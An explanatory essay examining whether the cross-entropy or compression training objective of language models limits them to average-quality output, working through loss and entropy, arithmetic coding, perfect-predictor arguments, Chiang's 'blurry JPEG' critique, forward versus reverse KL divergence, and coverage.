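# Whether Cross-Entropy or Compression Is an Adequate Training Objective for High-Quality, Non-Average Output

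## What cross-entropy and compression measure

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by training a neural network to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, adjusting the network to give the true continuation more probability. They measure the error with the cross-entropy loss. A model with a low loss on some text can also compress that text into a small file, so people often describe the training objective as compression. Researchers disagree about whether such an objective can produce excellent writing, reasoning or code, or whether it limits a model to the quality of the ordinary text it learned from.

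The fiction writer Ted Chiang made the critics' case in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (The New Yorker, 2024). A program that writes a long story from a short prompt has to make thousands of choices that the user didn't. One way, he wrote, is to average the choices other writers have made, which amounts to making the least interesting choices possible. Still Water's *Why your AI outputs feel "average"* concedes that this is a simplification but defends it, arguing that language models are "averaging machines".

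Defenders argue that good prediction requires understanding. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next piece of text well means understanding the reality that produced it, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote it. He thought a good enough predictor could therefore extrapolate how a person wiser than anyone in the data would behave. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said in November 2026 that developers first train a compressor, and that most of their later work draws out abilities the compressor already has.

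### Loss, entropy and perplexity

A token is the unit of text that a language model predicts, a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In training, the loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the cross-entropy loss is the average of this over all positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that the probabilities of the other tokens drop out of the formula. If the logarithm is base 2, the loss is measured in bits.

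Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the", and the model allows three next words: "mat" with probability 0.5, "sofa" with 0.25 and "roof" with 0.25. If the next word is "mat", the loss is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. If it is "sofa" or "roof", the loss is −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits. Each halving of the probability costs one more bit. Now suppose that, across the whole body of text, the three words follow this opening in just those proportions. The average loss is then

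0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

This figure is the entropy of the data, the loss that remains when the model's probabilities match the data exactly. It is above zero because more than one word can follow the opening, not because the model is flawed.

A worse model might have "mat" and "roof" the wrong way round, at 0.25 and 0.5. Its average loss is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1, or 1.75 bits. The extra quarter of a bit is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the part of the loss that a better model could remove. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, write the training objective as this sum, with P for the distribution of the data and Q for that of the model:

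H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q), where KL(P‖Q) is the average over the data of log (P/Q).

The entropy term H(P) doesn't depend on the model, so training can reduce only the divergence. If a model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "mat", the most common word, and 0.01 to each of the other two, its loss is very small when "mat" comes up and 6.6 bits when it doesn't, for an average of about 3.3 bits. A model that spread its probability evenly over the three words would have an average loss of only 1.6 bits. Cross-entropy therefore does not reward a model for treating the most common continuation as the only one.

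Nobody knows the entropy of real text. Pachocki concedes this about the data OpenAI uses to track its own models. A falling loss therefore shows that a model has improved, but not how much further the loss could fall.

Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. In the example, perplexity is 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.8 words. Perplexity is measured per token, so it depends on how a model's tokenizer splits the text. Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexity only between models that use the same tokenizer.

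Developers use these measures to grade the network's probabilities, however the network computes them. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that evolution similarly selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. He cites work by the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network tracks its place in the line with helix-shaped structures in a six-dimensional space. This is a fair answer to the claim that a next-token predictor can only shuffle word frequencies, but it doesn't show whether the resulting text is any good.

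### Why a low loss means a small file

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the total loss on a text is minus the logarithm of its probability. In information theory, this loss is also a code length. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) states Claude Shannon's classical result that if symbols follow distribution P and are encoded with a code designed for Q, the expected code length is the cross-entropy between the two.

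A method called arithmetic coding reaches this length almost exactly. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, set out the procedure:

1. Take the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability under the model.
2. Keep the share that belongs to the actual first token and discard the rest.
3. Divide what is left in the same way, using the model's probabilities for the second token, and carry on to the end of the text.
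4. Store the shortest binary number that picks out the final interval.

Each binary digit cuts the remaining part of the line in half, with 0 keeping the lower half and 1 the upper. For the three words about the cat, the result looks like this.

| Next word | Probability | Loss | Share of the line | Digits stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| sofa | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.5 to 0.75 | 10 |
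| roof | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.75 to 1 | 11 |

The number of binary digits equals the loss in bits. If "sofa" comes up and the word after it also has probability 0.25, the coder might keep the interval from 0.625 to 0.6875. The four digits 1010 identify that interval, and the total loss is four bits. The more likely a text is, the wider its final interval and the fewer digits are needed to locate it.

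Real probabilities are rarely exact halves or quarters. Delétang and colleagues encode the four letters "AIXI" as an example, with a probability of 0.45 for the opening "A". After the last letter, the coder has fixed the digits 0101, but these still fit more than one text, so it must extend them to 0101010 to make the code unambiguous. The coder does this rounding once, at the end of the text, not at every token. Mazor and colleagues put the overhead at no more than 2 bits per text. An article of 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 3 bits per token would therefore take at most 3,002 bits.

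To unpack the file, the receiver runs the same model. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the decoding loop, in which the receiver divides the interval as the sender did, finds the share that contains the stored number, writes down that share's token, adds it to the context and repeats. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version that used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model by current standards, to shrink 100 megabytes of Wikipedia text about sevenfold. The scheme is lossless if both ends use the identical model, tokenizer and settings.

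Minimising cross-entropy and maximising lossless compression are the same objective, because every bit that training takes off the total loss also shortens the compressed file by one bit. It is therefore inconsistent to hold that cross-entropy is too crude a target while compression is a deep one. Defenders of cross-entropy who say that language models compress well are also only restating that the models predict well, which adds no further evidence.

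The word "compression" does carry some associations that the equivalence doesn't support. People like to say that to understand something is to find a short description of it, and a short description ought to include the description of the model. Training by cross-entropy puts no price on the model's size. Delétang and colleagues ran both sets of accounts on a gigabyte of Wikipedia. Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, cut the text to 8.9% of its size, where the common program gzip managed 32.3%. With the model's own parameters included, the "compressed" version came to about fourteen times the original. (There is a more forgiving way to count, which charges for the training program and for the losses the model ran up while learning from the data, but not for the finished parameters.)

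The equivalence is also weaker in the other direction, from compression to prediction. Mazor and colleagues prove that an efficient compressor yields an equally good next-token predictor if it preserves the alphabetical order of its inputs, as arithmetic coding does. Without that condition, the result fails if one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. An efficient program could then compress some data perfectly, while every efficient next-token predictor would have an excess loss on that data that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Compression in general is therefore a broader notion than language modelling, though the two coincide for the kind of compressor that a language model makes.

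### From probabilities to text

A trained model supplies probabilities, and a decoding method uses them to choose the words. The simplest method is greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at every step. Jurafsky and Martin report that the result is generic and often repetitive, and that practitioners avoid it with large models. The alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. Plain sampling can produce strange sentences because, although each odd token is improbable, there are so many of them that together they turn up often.

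Most systems compromise by using a temperature, a number τ that the software divides the model's internal scores by before turning them into probabilities. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as training left them. Below 1, probability shifts towards the likelier tokens. In the textbook's example, the candidates after "So long and thanks for" are "all", "the", "your" and "that", with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95, and sampling is nearly the same as greedy decoding. When text generated at a low temperature is dull, part of the cause is the temperature setting, which is separate from the cross-entropy objective.

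Training also goes beyond prediction. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict a large body of text, and the result is a base model. Post-training is everything after that, and Jurafsky and Martin divide it into two parts. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. The text is different, but the objective is still the cross-entropy loss. They then show the model pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, and train it to produce the preferred kind.

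Some writers blame this later training for the blandness that Chiang complained of. In a forum discussion of his essay, also titled *Why AI isn't going to make art*, one participant quotes a reply by the essayist Gwern, who says that base models are often wacky and unexpected, and that preference tuning restricts a model that can mimic every style to a narrow range. Nathan Lambert makes a similar argument in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*. He says that preference training balances style against helpfulness, clarity and honesty, that style is harder to measure than the others, and that pooling the tastes of many users suppresses quirks. Both men know these systems well, but they are giving informed opinions without measurements to support them. Still, they raise a real difficulty for the critics, because most people have only used language models after post-training, and a dull reply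 from a chatbot can't by itself show that the pretraining loss is at fault.

### Three meanings of "average"

The word "average" can mean a mean, a mode or a typical draw, and these can be very different. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The mean is 0.6 heads per toss, which no single toss can produce. The mode, or most likely sequence, is 100 heads in a row, but its probability is below one in 10²², so in practice it never occurs. A typical draw has roughly 60 heads in no particular order. Any one such sequence is less likely than 100 heads, but there are about 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads, and the sequences with roughly 60 heads together account for nearly all the probability.

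Text has no mean in the ordinary sense. As Gwern's reply points out, nothing lies halfway between the letters "a" and "b", so the sampler has to pick one and continue from it. Still Water's post appeals to the mathematical space in which a model represents words as points, which can be averaged. But the network's last step assigns probabilities to separate tokens, and a 50% chance of "mat" and a 25% chance of "sofa" do not combine into something in between.

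Another participant in the same forum discussion had the mode in mind, calling the output of generative AI the most likely version of a text with some noise added. Greedy decoding is a rough way to find the mode, but it can miss it. If "mat" has probability 0.5 and is followed by one of ten equally likely endings, each complete text that uses "mat" has probability 0.05. If "sofa" has probability 0.25 and is always followed by a full stop, the text ending in "sofa" has probability 0.25. Greedy decoding picks "mat" and so misses the most likely text.

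The critics have a much better argument about the remaining case, the typical draw, which is what sampling at a temperature of 1 gives. If most of the text that fits a prompt is mediocre, a model that matches the data will mostly write mediocre text. This is the strongest reading of Chiang's essay, though it isn't quite what he wrote.

Judging an output mediocre requires a standard from outside the loss. Quality, in a testable sense, is how good an output is by a stated standard, such as expert judgement, a correct answer or games won, regardless of how common the output is. Cross-entropy has no term for quality, so at a given probability, a token from a great novel and a token from an advertisement add the same amount to the loss. Jurafsky and Martin note that prediction training also has no way to ensure that generated text is true. Developers do apply their own standards before training,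 when they filter web pages with classifiers that often favour text resembling Wikipedia or books, so the data a model learns to match already reflects their choices. Jurafsky and Martin call quality subjective, and different developers train their filters differently.

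## What a perfect predictor would write

A perfect predictor would have the lowest cross-entropy loss that any model could reach on its data, given unlimited computing power. None of its faults would come from unfinished training, so if its writing were still mostly mediocre, the cause would have to be the objective, the data or the way people generated text with it.

### The lowest possible loss

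The loss is the entropy of the data, which training can't change, plus the KL divergence between data and model. Gibbs' inequality states that this divergence is never negative. The proof starts from the fact that ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive number z, with equality only at z = 1. Let P(x) be the probability of a text x in the data and Q(x) its probability under the model. For each text that occurs in the data, put z = Q(x)/P(x):

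ln (Q(x)/P(x)) ≤ Q(x)/P(x) − 1.

Now multiply both sides by P(x) and add up over all those texts. The left side becomes −KL(P‖Q). The right side becomes the sum of Q(x) minus the sum of P(x). The second sum is exactly 1 and the first is at most 1, so the right side is at most zero. Hence

KL(P‖Q) ≥ 0,

with equality only when Q(x) = P(x) for every text. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the entire distribution, with rare texts at their own rate and common ones at theirs. Mazor and colleagues also show that the divergence over whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over what came before. A model with the right probabilities for every next token therefore has the right probabilities for whole texts too.

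Squared error, unlike cross-entropy, favours the average. If a program must guess a single number c and its penalty is the squared distance from the true value, the average penalty is the variance of the true values plus (c − m)², where m is their mean, so the best guess is m. Suppose a pixel is black (0) in half of a set of photographs and white (1) in the other half. Guessing mid-grey (0.5) gives an average penalty of 0.25, while guessing black or white gives 0.5. No photograph has grey there, and a program that guesses this way at every pixel produces a blur. A model trained by cross-entropy would give black and white a probability of one half each, and a sampler would then pick one of them.

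The blur comes from having to answer with a single value, more than from the formula for the penalty. If the program could answer with a full list of probabilities, squared error would also be lowest when those probabilities were the true ones.

### Ordinary and excellent authors

Suppose that ordinary authors wrote 90% of the texts in the data and excellent authors wrote 10%. Given a neutral prompt that both groups are equally likely to write, a perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 will produce an excellent continuation 10% of the time. Reducing the loss further can't raise that percentage, because a perfect predictor already has the lowest possible loss.

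The 10% applies to whole texts. Suppose an excellent author would open with a certain word with probability 0.06 and an ordinary author with probability 0.02. The model gives that word a probability of

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.024.

This is an average of the authors' choices, much as Chiang described. But if the sampler picks the word, the chance that such a text comes from an excellent author rises to 0.006/0.024, or 25%, and the model's next prediction reflects this. If each of the next three words is also three times as likely to come from an excellent author, the chance rises to 50%, then 75%, then 90%. A text that starts well will therefore usually continue well instead of reverting to the average of all authors.

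A user can also put the good opening in the prompt. If excellent authors are three times as likely as others to write each of four words, they are 81 times as likely to write all four. Those words raise the odds that the author is excellent from 1:9 to 9:1, so the same model continues with excellent text 90% of the time.

The effect runs the other way as well. A prompt three times likelier from an ordinary author lowers the odds to 1 to 27, and the chance of excellent text falls below 4%. A perfect predictor would continue a clumsy prompt clumsily. Nor does it help much to announce that a masterpiece follows, unless excellent authors' texts carry such announcements more often than ordinary ones do. (Weighting the better texts more heavily in training would change the 10% itself, but then the model would be learning a different distribution.)

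### Frequency and worth

Cross-entropy does not weight a token's loss by how much depends on getting that token right. Consider a 500-token summary of a medical trial that found that a drug did not reduce deaths. A summary that leaves out "not" reverses the finding and is worse than no summary. Suppose the evidence makes "not" practically certain, but a model gives it a probability of only 0.5. This adds 1 bit to the loss. At an average of 3 bits per token, the total loss is 1,500 bits, so the mistake accounts for less than 0.1% of it. An average improvement of 0.01 bits per token would reduce the loss by 5 bits, and could come entirely from better prediction of commas and stock phrases.

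Even a perfect predictor reproduces errors in its training data. If 2% of the summaries in the data drop a necessary "not", and nothing in the earlier text shows which ones will, a perfect predictor also drops it 2% of the time. A model that never made this mistake would have a higher loss, even though readers would prefer its summaries.

### The blurry JPEG

Chiang's earlier essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), compares language models to lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail. His example is a floor plan copied on a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13, because the copier had treated the labels as similar enough to store only one. Chiang then imagines compressing the text of the web to one per cent of its size. The result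 would keep the gist, lose the wording and fill gaps with plausible inventions. He thinks ChatGPT is much like this, and that its false statements are compression artefacts.

The analogy is good so far. A language model can reproduce a text exactly using arithmetic coding, but only if the receiver has both the model and the stored digits that encode the text. A chatbot doesn't have those digits, so any wording its parameters don't hold is lost, and sampling replaces it with other wording.

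Chiang also says that image programs restore a lost pixel by averaging its neighbours, and that ChatGPT does the same with text. In his example, it describes losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence by finding the text that lies between two points. Lossy compression doesn't have to average, though, as the photocopier shows. The average of the three areas is 17.55, but the copier printed 14.13, a clear and genuine figure in the wrong place. A false statement sampled from a language model is usually the same kind of error. The sock passage isn't an average either, because it is fully about losing a sock and fully in the style of the Declaration.

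His evidence about understanding came from GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT. GPT-3 could add and subtract two-digit numbers but got only 10% of five-digit problems right, apparently because it didn't carry the 1. This was strong evidence that GPT-3 was far from a perfect predictor, but weaker evidence about the training objective. Later models do such arithmetic reliably, though their developers also trained them in other ways.

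Chiang wrote that the analogy would no longer apply once models wrote text good enough to train new models. The following month, Sutskever told Patel that AI already produced most of the data for reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model's own outputs are scored. By Chiang's test, the analogy was failing for those systems. But people had trained the scoring function, so the output was useful partly because it had been scored against a separate standard of quality.

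In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho agrees that JPEG and language models are both lossy but draws a different lesson. He treats compression as replacing one distribution with another that has a shorter description. The replacement may lose things that were likely in the original or give probability to things the original never contained. Invented detail is a defect in a compressed photograph, but in a language model it makes new sentences possible, and Cho calls it generalisation. He wants an explanation of which ingredients of modern training make the inventions good ones.

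Cho takes the original distribution to be the training set itself. By Gibbs' inequality, the perfect predictor would then put all its probability on texts it had already seen, and could only recite them. It would have the lowest possible cross-entropy on the training set but infinite cross-entropy on fresh text, because it would give that text a probability of zero. New writing requires a model of the process that produced the training set, so some of the mismatch that Chiang calls blur is necessary.

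In the later essay for The New Yorker, Chiang says that asking a program to mimic a particular writer produces a highly derivative story. In the author example, such a request replaces the whole population with one author's habits. Without such a request, a perfect predictor would make each choice the user left open by drawing at random from what authors would have chosen at that point, given everything before it. Those choices would be as good as the authors they matched. Chiang also objects that a program has no intention to communicate, but that would apply equally to a model trained on any other objective.

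### Compression and understanding

Since 2006 Marcus Hutter, now at Google DeepMind, has offered a cash prize for compressing a one-gigabyte snapshot of Wikipedia without loss. When Chiang wrote about it, the record was about 115 megabytes. Hutter expects better compression to help produce human-level AI, because compressing text as far as possible requires understanding it. Chiang gives the example of a file containing a million sums. To compress it as far as possible, a program would probably have to derive the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which would also work on sums outside the file. Chiang accepts the principle but doubts that ChatGPT had come close to that kind of understanding.

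The theory goes back to 1964, when Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that combines every prediction program that anyone could write. Delétang and colleagues, Hutter among them, give the formula. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(q), so shorter programs count for more, and the probability of a text x is the weighted sum

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x).

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives

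−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

Solomonoff's predictor therefore needs at most ℓ(q) more bits than program q to encode a text, however long the text is. Suppose a program of a million bits captured everything predictable in human writing. Over a trillion tokens, the predictor would need at most a millionth of a bit more per token than that program, on average. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so the predictor is an ideal to approximate.

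This is a strong argument that a predictor can keep improving after it has learned the shallow patterns, but it doesn't change the author example. Given enough of that data and a neutral prompt, Solomonoff's predictor would still write ordinary prose about nine times in ten.

Sutskever drew on the same theory in a 2023 lecture, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*. He was puzzled that training on one objective should help with another, which is the one people care about. His answer begins with two files, X and Y. A good enough compressor that works on both together can use the patterns in X to shorten Y, so that

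C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y),

where C is the compressed size. The saving measures the structure that the two files share. Let X be a huge body of raw text and Y the answers to some task. A compressor that does its job well on both will have found whatever X contains that helps with Y. If X is random noise there is nothing to find, as Sutskever admits, and his guarantee is only that no one else could have got more out of it. He regards the training of a large neural network as a practical stand-in for the search over all programs.

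He took his evidence from images, because simpler explanations were available for text models. In 2020 OpenAI trained a network to predict the next pixel of a picture, then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activity. The better the network predicted pixels, the better the classifier did. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the results came close to matching those of the best comparable methods.

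Predicting pixels had produced features that separate a cat from a truck, but the classifier still needed labels from people to specify that this was the distinction they wanted. The experiment fits the defenders' claim that prediction builds abilities for later training to draw out, but it is not evidence that the raw predictor's own pictures were any good.

### When predicting is harder than writing

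Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a predictor may need more ability than the people it predicts. He imagines a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The person who compiled it only had to multiply, but a model has to factor each product to predict the primes. If the primes have a hundred digits, a model that can't factor has a loss of more than 320 bits on the first one, and can then get the second by division. Similarly, predicting a paper's results section requires predicting what happened in an experiment, and a model may have to predict a polished paragraph that took its author hours to write. Yudkowsky concludes that the task's difficulty isn't limited by human intelligence.

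Several reviewers of the post accepted this conclusion but disputed the reasoning. One complained that the title is about what GPTs are, while the argument covers only the task developers train them on. The complaint is fair. Learning to factor would lower a model's loss, but that doesn't mean any model will learn to do it, and a model that can't will still incur the 320 bits of loss.

Mazor and colleagues use a similar arrangement to prove that a text can be compressed to fewer bits than an efficient next-token predictor's loss on it. They start with a random seed of n bits, which a pseudorandom generator stretches into 2n bits that no efficient program can distinguish from random ones. Each text in their data consists of those 2n bits followed by the seed. A compressor needs only n bits, because it can store the seed and recompute the rest later. An efficient next-token predictor has to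 predict the 2n bits before it sees the seed, and because it can't distinguish them from random bits, its loss on them is about 2n bits. With a 1,000-bit seed, the compressed file is 1,000 bits long and the predictor's loss is roughly 2,000 bits or more.

The difficulty is that the seed comes after the output computed from it. If the seed came first, the predictor would need n bits to encode it and could then compute everything that followed. People also often put a result before the work that led to it, as when a theorem is printed above its proof. The paper's proof assumes that one-way functions exist, since pseudorandom generators depend on them. If they don't exist, the paper shows that any good compressor yields a nearly ideal predictor.

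For compressors that preserve alphabetical order, no such assumption is necessary, and the proof shows how to build the model by feeding random bits to the decompressor. A text with an L-bit code comes out with probability at least 2^(−L), so the model's loss on that text is at most L bits. Texts with the same beginning are next to each other in alphabetical order, and so are their codes, so a program can find the probability of a given beginning by searching for the two ends of the block they form.

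Delétang and colleagues had used a rougher method to turn compressors such as gzip into predictors, comparing how much each possible next token would lengthen the compressed file. Lengths come in whole bits, so the method can't represent probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.4 exactly, and the small errors at each token add up. Mazor and colleagues' method works from complete texts and avoids this problem.

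By the same recipe, an ideal compressor given random bits would produce texts at about the rate at which they occur in the data, so in the author example about nine in ten would be ordinary. Hutter and Sutskever may well be right about the knowledge that compression requires, but describing a model as a compressor rather than a predictor doesn't improve its typical output.

### Writing like an expert, or better

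A perfect predictor of expert writing can also produce it, because if its probabilities match an expert's at every point, text sampled from it is statistically indistinguishable from the expert's own. The predictor has to give a probability to every possible next word before seeing which one the expert chose, and sampling requires only those probabilities. Recognising a fine sentence is a different skill, which many critics have without being able to write one, because it only requires comparing finished sentences. The remaining difficulty is to make clear in the prompt that an expert is writing.

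Writing better than an expert is much harder to get from the objective. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a person by guessing which errors that person will make. She needn't be prone to those errors herself. But she does perform them, and so would a perfect predictor. A model that could factor enormous numbers would still give the wrong answer when continuing the work of a mathematician who got it wrong. So even if Yudkowsky is right that prediction can require more than human ability, ordinary sampling would tend to hide it. (A low temperature can help where experts make different mistakes, by picking out the answer on which most of them agree.)

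Sutskever proposed to Patel that one could ask the model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. Gibbs' inequality doesn't support this, because if a prompt has zero probability in the data, nothing the model writes after it affects the loss. Mazor and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, where they fill in arbitrary predictions after impossible openings without changing the model's distribution. Two models with the same perfect loss could therefore respond to such a prompt completely differently. Where similar prompts do occur in the data, for instance in novels about sages, human authors with the usual range of ability wrote what comes next, so a perfect predictor would reproduce their idea of wisdom.

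The proposal therefore depends on how a real network generalises beyond its data, and Sutskever has since become less optimistic about that. In a later interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who masters every technique in competitive programming over 10,000 hours of practice, but has a worse career than a student who did well after 100 hours. He was talking about models after both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so his criticism isn't of cross-entropy alone. But he also said that a fifteen-year-old, after seeing a tiny fraction of the data, knows far less than a model but somehow knows it more deeply.

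## Where an imperfect predictor goes wrong

Real models never reach the lowest possible loss, because they have a limited size and learn from limited text. Their final softmax step also gives every token a probability above zero, so even nonsense gets a small share. The quality of a model's writing therefore depends partly on which errors add a lot to the loss and which add almost nothing.

### Forward and reverse divergence

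Researchers call the divergence in the training objective, KL(P‖Q), the forward KL divergence. It is an average over real texts. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over texts the model writes, of log (Q/P).

Both are zero for a perfect model, but they weigh errors differently. Suppose one model never produces a certain 1% of real texts but produces the rest in the right proportions. Another can produce every real text, but assigns 1% of its probability to junk that never occurs in the data.

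| Error | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 1% of real texts | infinite | 0.0145 bits |
| Produces junk 1% of the time | 0.0145 bits | infinite |

The model that produces junk gives every real text 99% of its proper probability, so its forward divergence is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits. The probability it gives to junk isn't measured directly, because training measures the loss only on texts that exist. The other model gives some real texts a probability of zero, which makes its forward divergence infinite. A real network would give those texts a tiny probability instead. If it gave them a millionth of their proper probability, the forward divergence would be about 0.185 bits, still nearly 13 times that of the model that produces junk.

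*MIXCE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains models on a mixture of the forward and reverse divergences, which it calls "zero-avoiding" and "zero-forcing" respectively. According to the paper, a model trained on the forward divergence also has to cover any noise in its data, and tends to spread probability over nearby nonsense.

### Small leaks in long texts

A language model can go wrong at every token, so a small leak adds up. Suppose that at each position a model gives 1% of its probability to tokens that no writer would put there, and divides the other 99% perfectly. The leak adds 0.0145 bits per token to the loss. If the loss is around 3 bits per token, that is less than half a per cent of it. But a 200-token text is free of junk only if all 200 draws avoid it, and the chance of that is

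0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

About 87% of the model's texts would contain at least one junk token. Cutting the chance of junk at each token to 0.1% would raise the share of clean texts from 13% to 82%. Readers would notice that improvement, but it would lower the loss by only 0.013 bits per token.

An imperfect model gives some probability to junk tokens, but decoding can keep many of them from being sampled. One common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 95%, and discards the rest. But a surprising and excellent word may be as improbable as a junk token, in which case the method discards both. Some of the dullness of generated text may therefore come from the decoding method and not from the model's probabilities.

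The calculation also assumes that errors are equally likely at every token and independent of each other. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that neither is true. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context, and they expect errors on the others to become rarer as the text goes on. If only those 9% had the 1% risk of error, a 200-token text would have 18 risky tokens and an 83% chance of containing no errors. The paper synthesizes other people's results, and nobody has yet measured its separate error rates together on one benchmark. Still, current models write many coherent pages, which they couldn't do if the simple calculation were accurate.

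Whether errors build up with length also depends on whether the network can represent the data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the two cases. If some setting of the model's parameters matches the data exactly, training on more examples brings the model's texts closer to real ones at a rate that doesn't depend on their length. If no setting does, next-token training can produce a model whose error grows in proportion to length, even when a much better setting exists.

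They also prove that any objective that adds up a separate penalty for each token has this weakness, so replacing cross-entropy with another token-by-token loss would not solve the problem. A method that compares whole sequences can avoid the weakness in principle, but the one they describe is impractical to compute.

A model can have a low loss even when almost everything it produces is noise. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows this by mixing an excellent image model with noise, so that 99% of the mixture's outputs are noise. The mixture still gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gives it, so its loss is higher by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per image. This is a small increase, since the losses of different models can differ by thousands of bits even on tiny images.

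The same mixture can be very useful when it has text to continue. A few sensible words in the prompt would be enough to shift the model's predictions to the good part of the mixture, just as a good opening shifted them toward the excellent authors. A prompt would not fix a model that misplaces some probability at every token.

### The 2015 case against maximum likelihood

Statisticians call minimising cross-entropy "maximum likelihood" training, because it picks the model that makes the training data most probable. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train Your Generative Model*, argued that it is the wrong objective for generating natural-looking samples. The text models of the time were small recurrent networks, trained with only real text as context. In use they had to continue their own output, and they often drifted into gibberish after one unlikely symbol.

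A popular remedy, scheduled sampling, replaced some of the real context with the model's own guesses during training. Huszár showed that the true distribution doesn't minimise the resulting objective. If the guesses replaced all of the real context, the model would learn which symbols are common at each position in a text, regardless of what came before.

Huszár's own diagnosis assumed that a person looking at samples finds them unnatural to the extent that they are surprising, and has an accurate sense of what is common in the world. The model should then keep the average of −log P(x) low over its own output, where P(x) is the real-world probability of x. This is cross-entropy with the roles of data and model reversed. Minimising this alone would lead the model to repeat the single most likely text, so Huszár added a term that favours variety. The sum is the reverse KL divergence.

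The choice between the two divergences matters when the model is too simple for the data. If the data form two separate clusters and the model can only form one, minimizing the forward divergence spreads the model over both clusters and the empty space between them. Minimizing the reverse divergence usually fits the model to the larger cluster and leaves out the other. Huszár conceded that nobody can train on the reverse divergence directly, because that requires the true probability of every text the model writes. He proposed approximating it with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell generated samples from real ones.

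Huszár was right about what the loss tolerates, but he judged output by whether it looked natural, and natural text can be mediocre. If a model dropped the excellent authors, who wrote 10% of the data in the earlier example, its reverse divergence would be only log₂ (1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and its output would still look natural. Its forward divergence would be infinite. Anyone who wants excellent output has reason to prefer the forward direction, because a filter can remove junk from a model's samples but can't add text that the model never writes.

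### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this preference into a theory. They ask whether a model gives good but rare answers enough probability to turn up in a feasible number of samples. Their measure is the coverage profile. For a prompt x and a response y from the data, it is

Cov_N = the probability that P(y|x) / Q(y|x) ≥ N.

The coverage profile, Cov_N, is the share of real responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so a low value is good despite the name. Suppose a model gives the excellent authors' texts a thousandth of their proper probability. Then Cov_N is 10%, their share of the texts, for every N up to 1,000 and zero above that. The forward KL divergence is the average of log (P/Q), so it can hide a small group of texts to which the model gives far too little probability. The coverage profile measures how often log (P/Q)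 is very large.

The number N comes from Best-of-N, a method that draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. If a model makes an answer 100 times too rare, finding it takes about 100 times as many draws. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the method's average score can fall below that of any reference source of answers, such as an expert. Cov₁₀₀ is the share of the expert's answers that the model makes at least 100 times too rare. If that share is no more than half and scores run from 0 to 1, then with about 920 draws the average score falls short of the expert's by at most Cov₁₀₀ plus 0.01.

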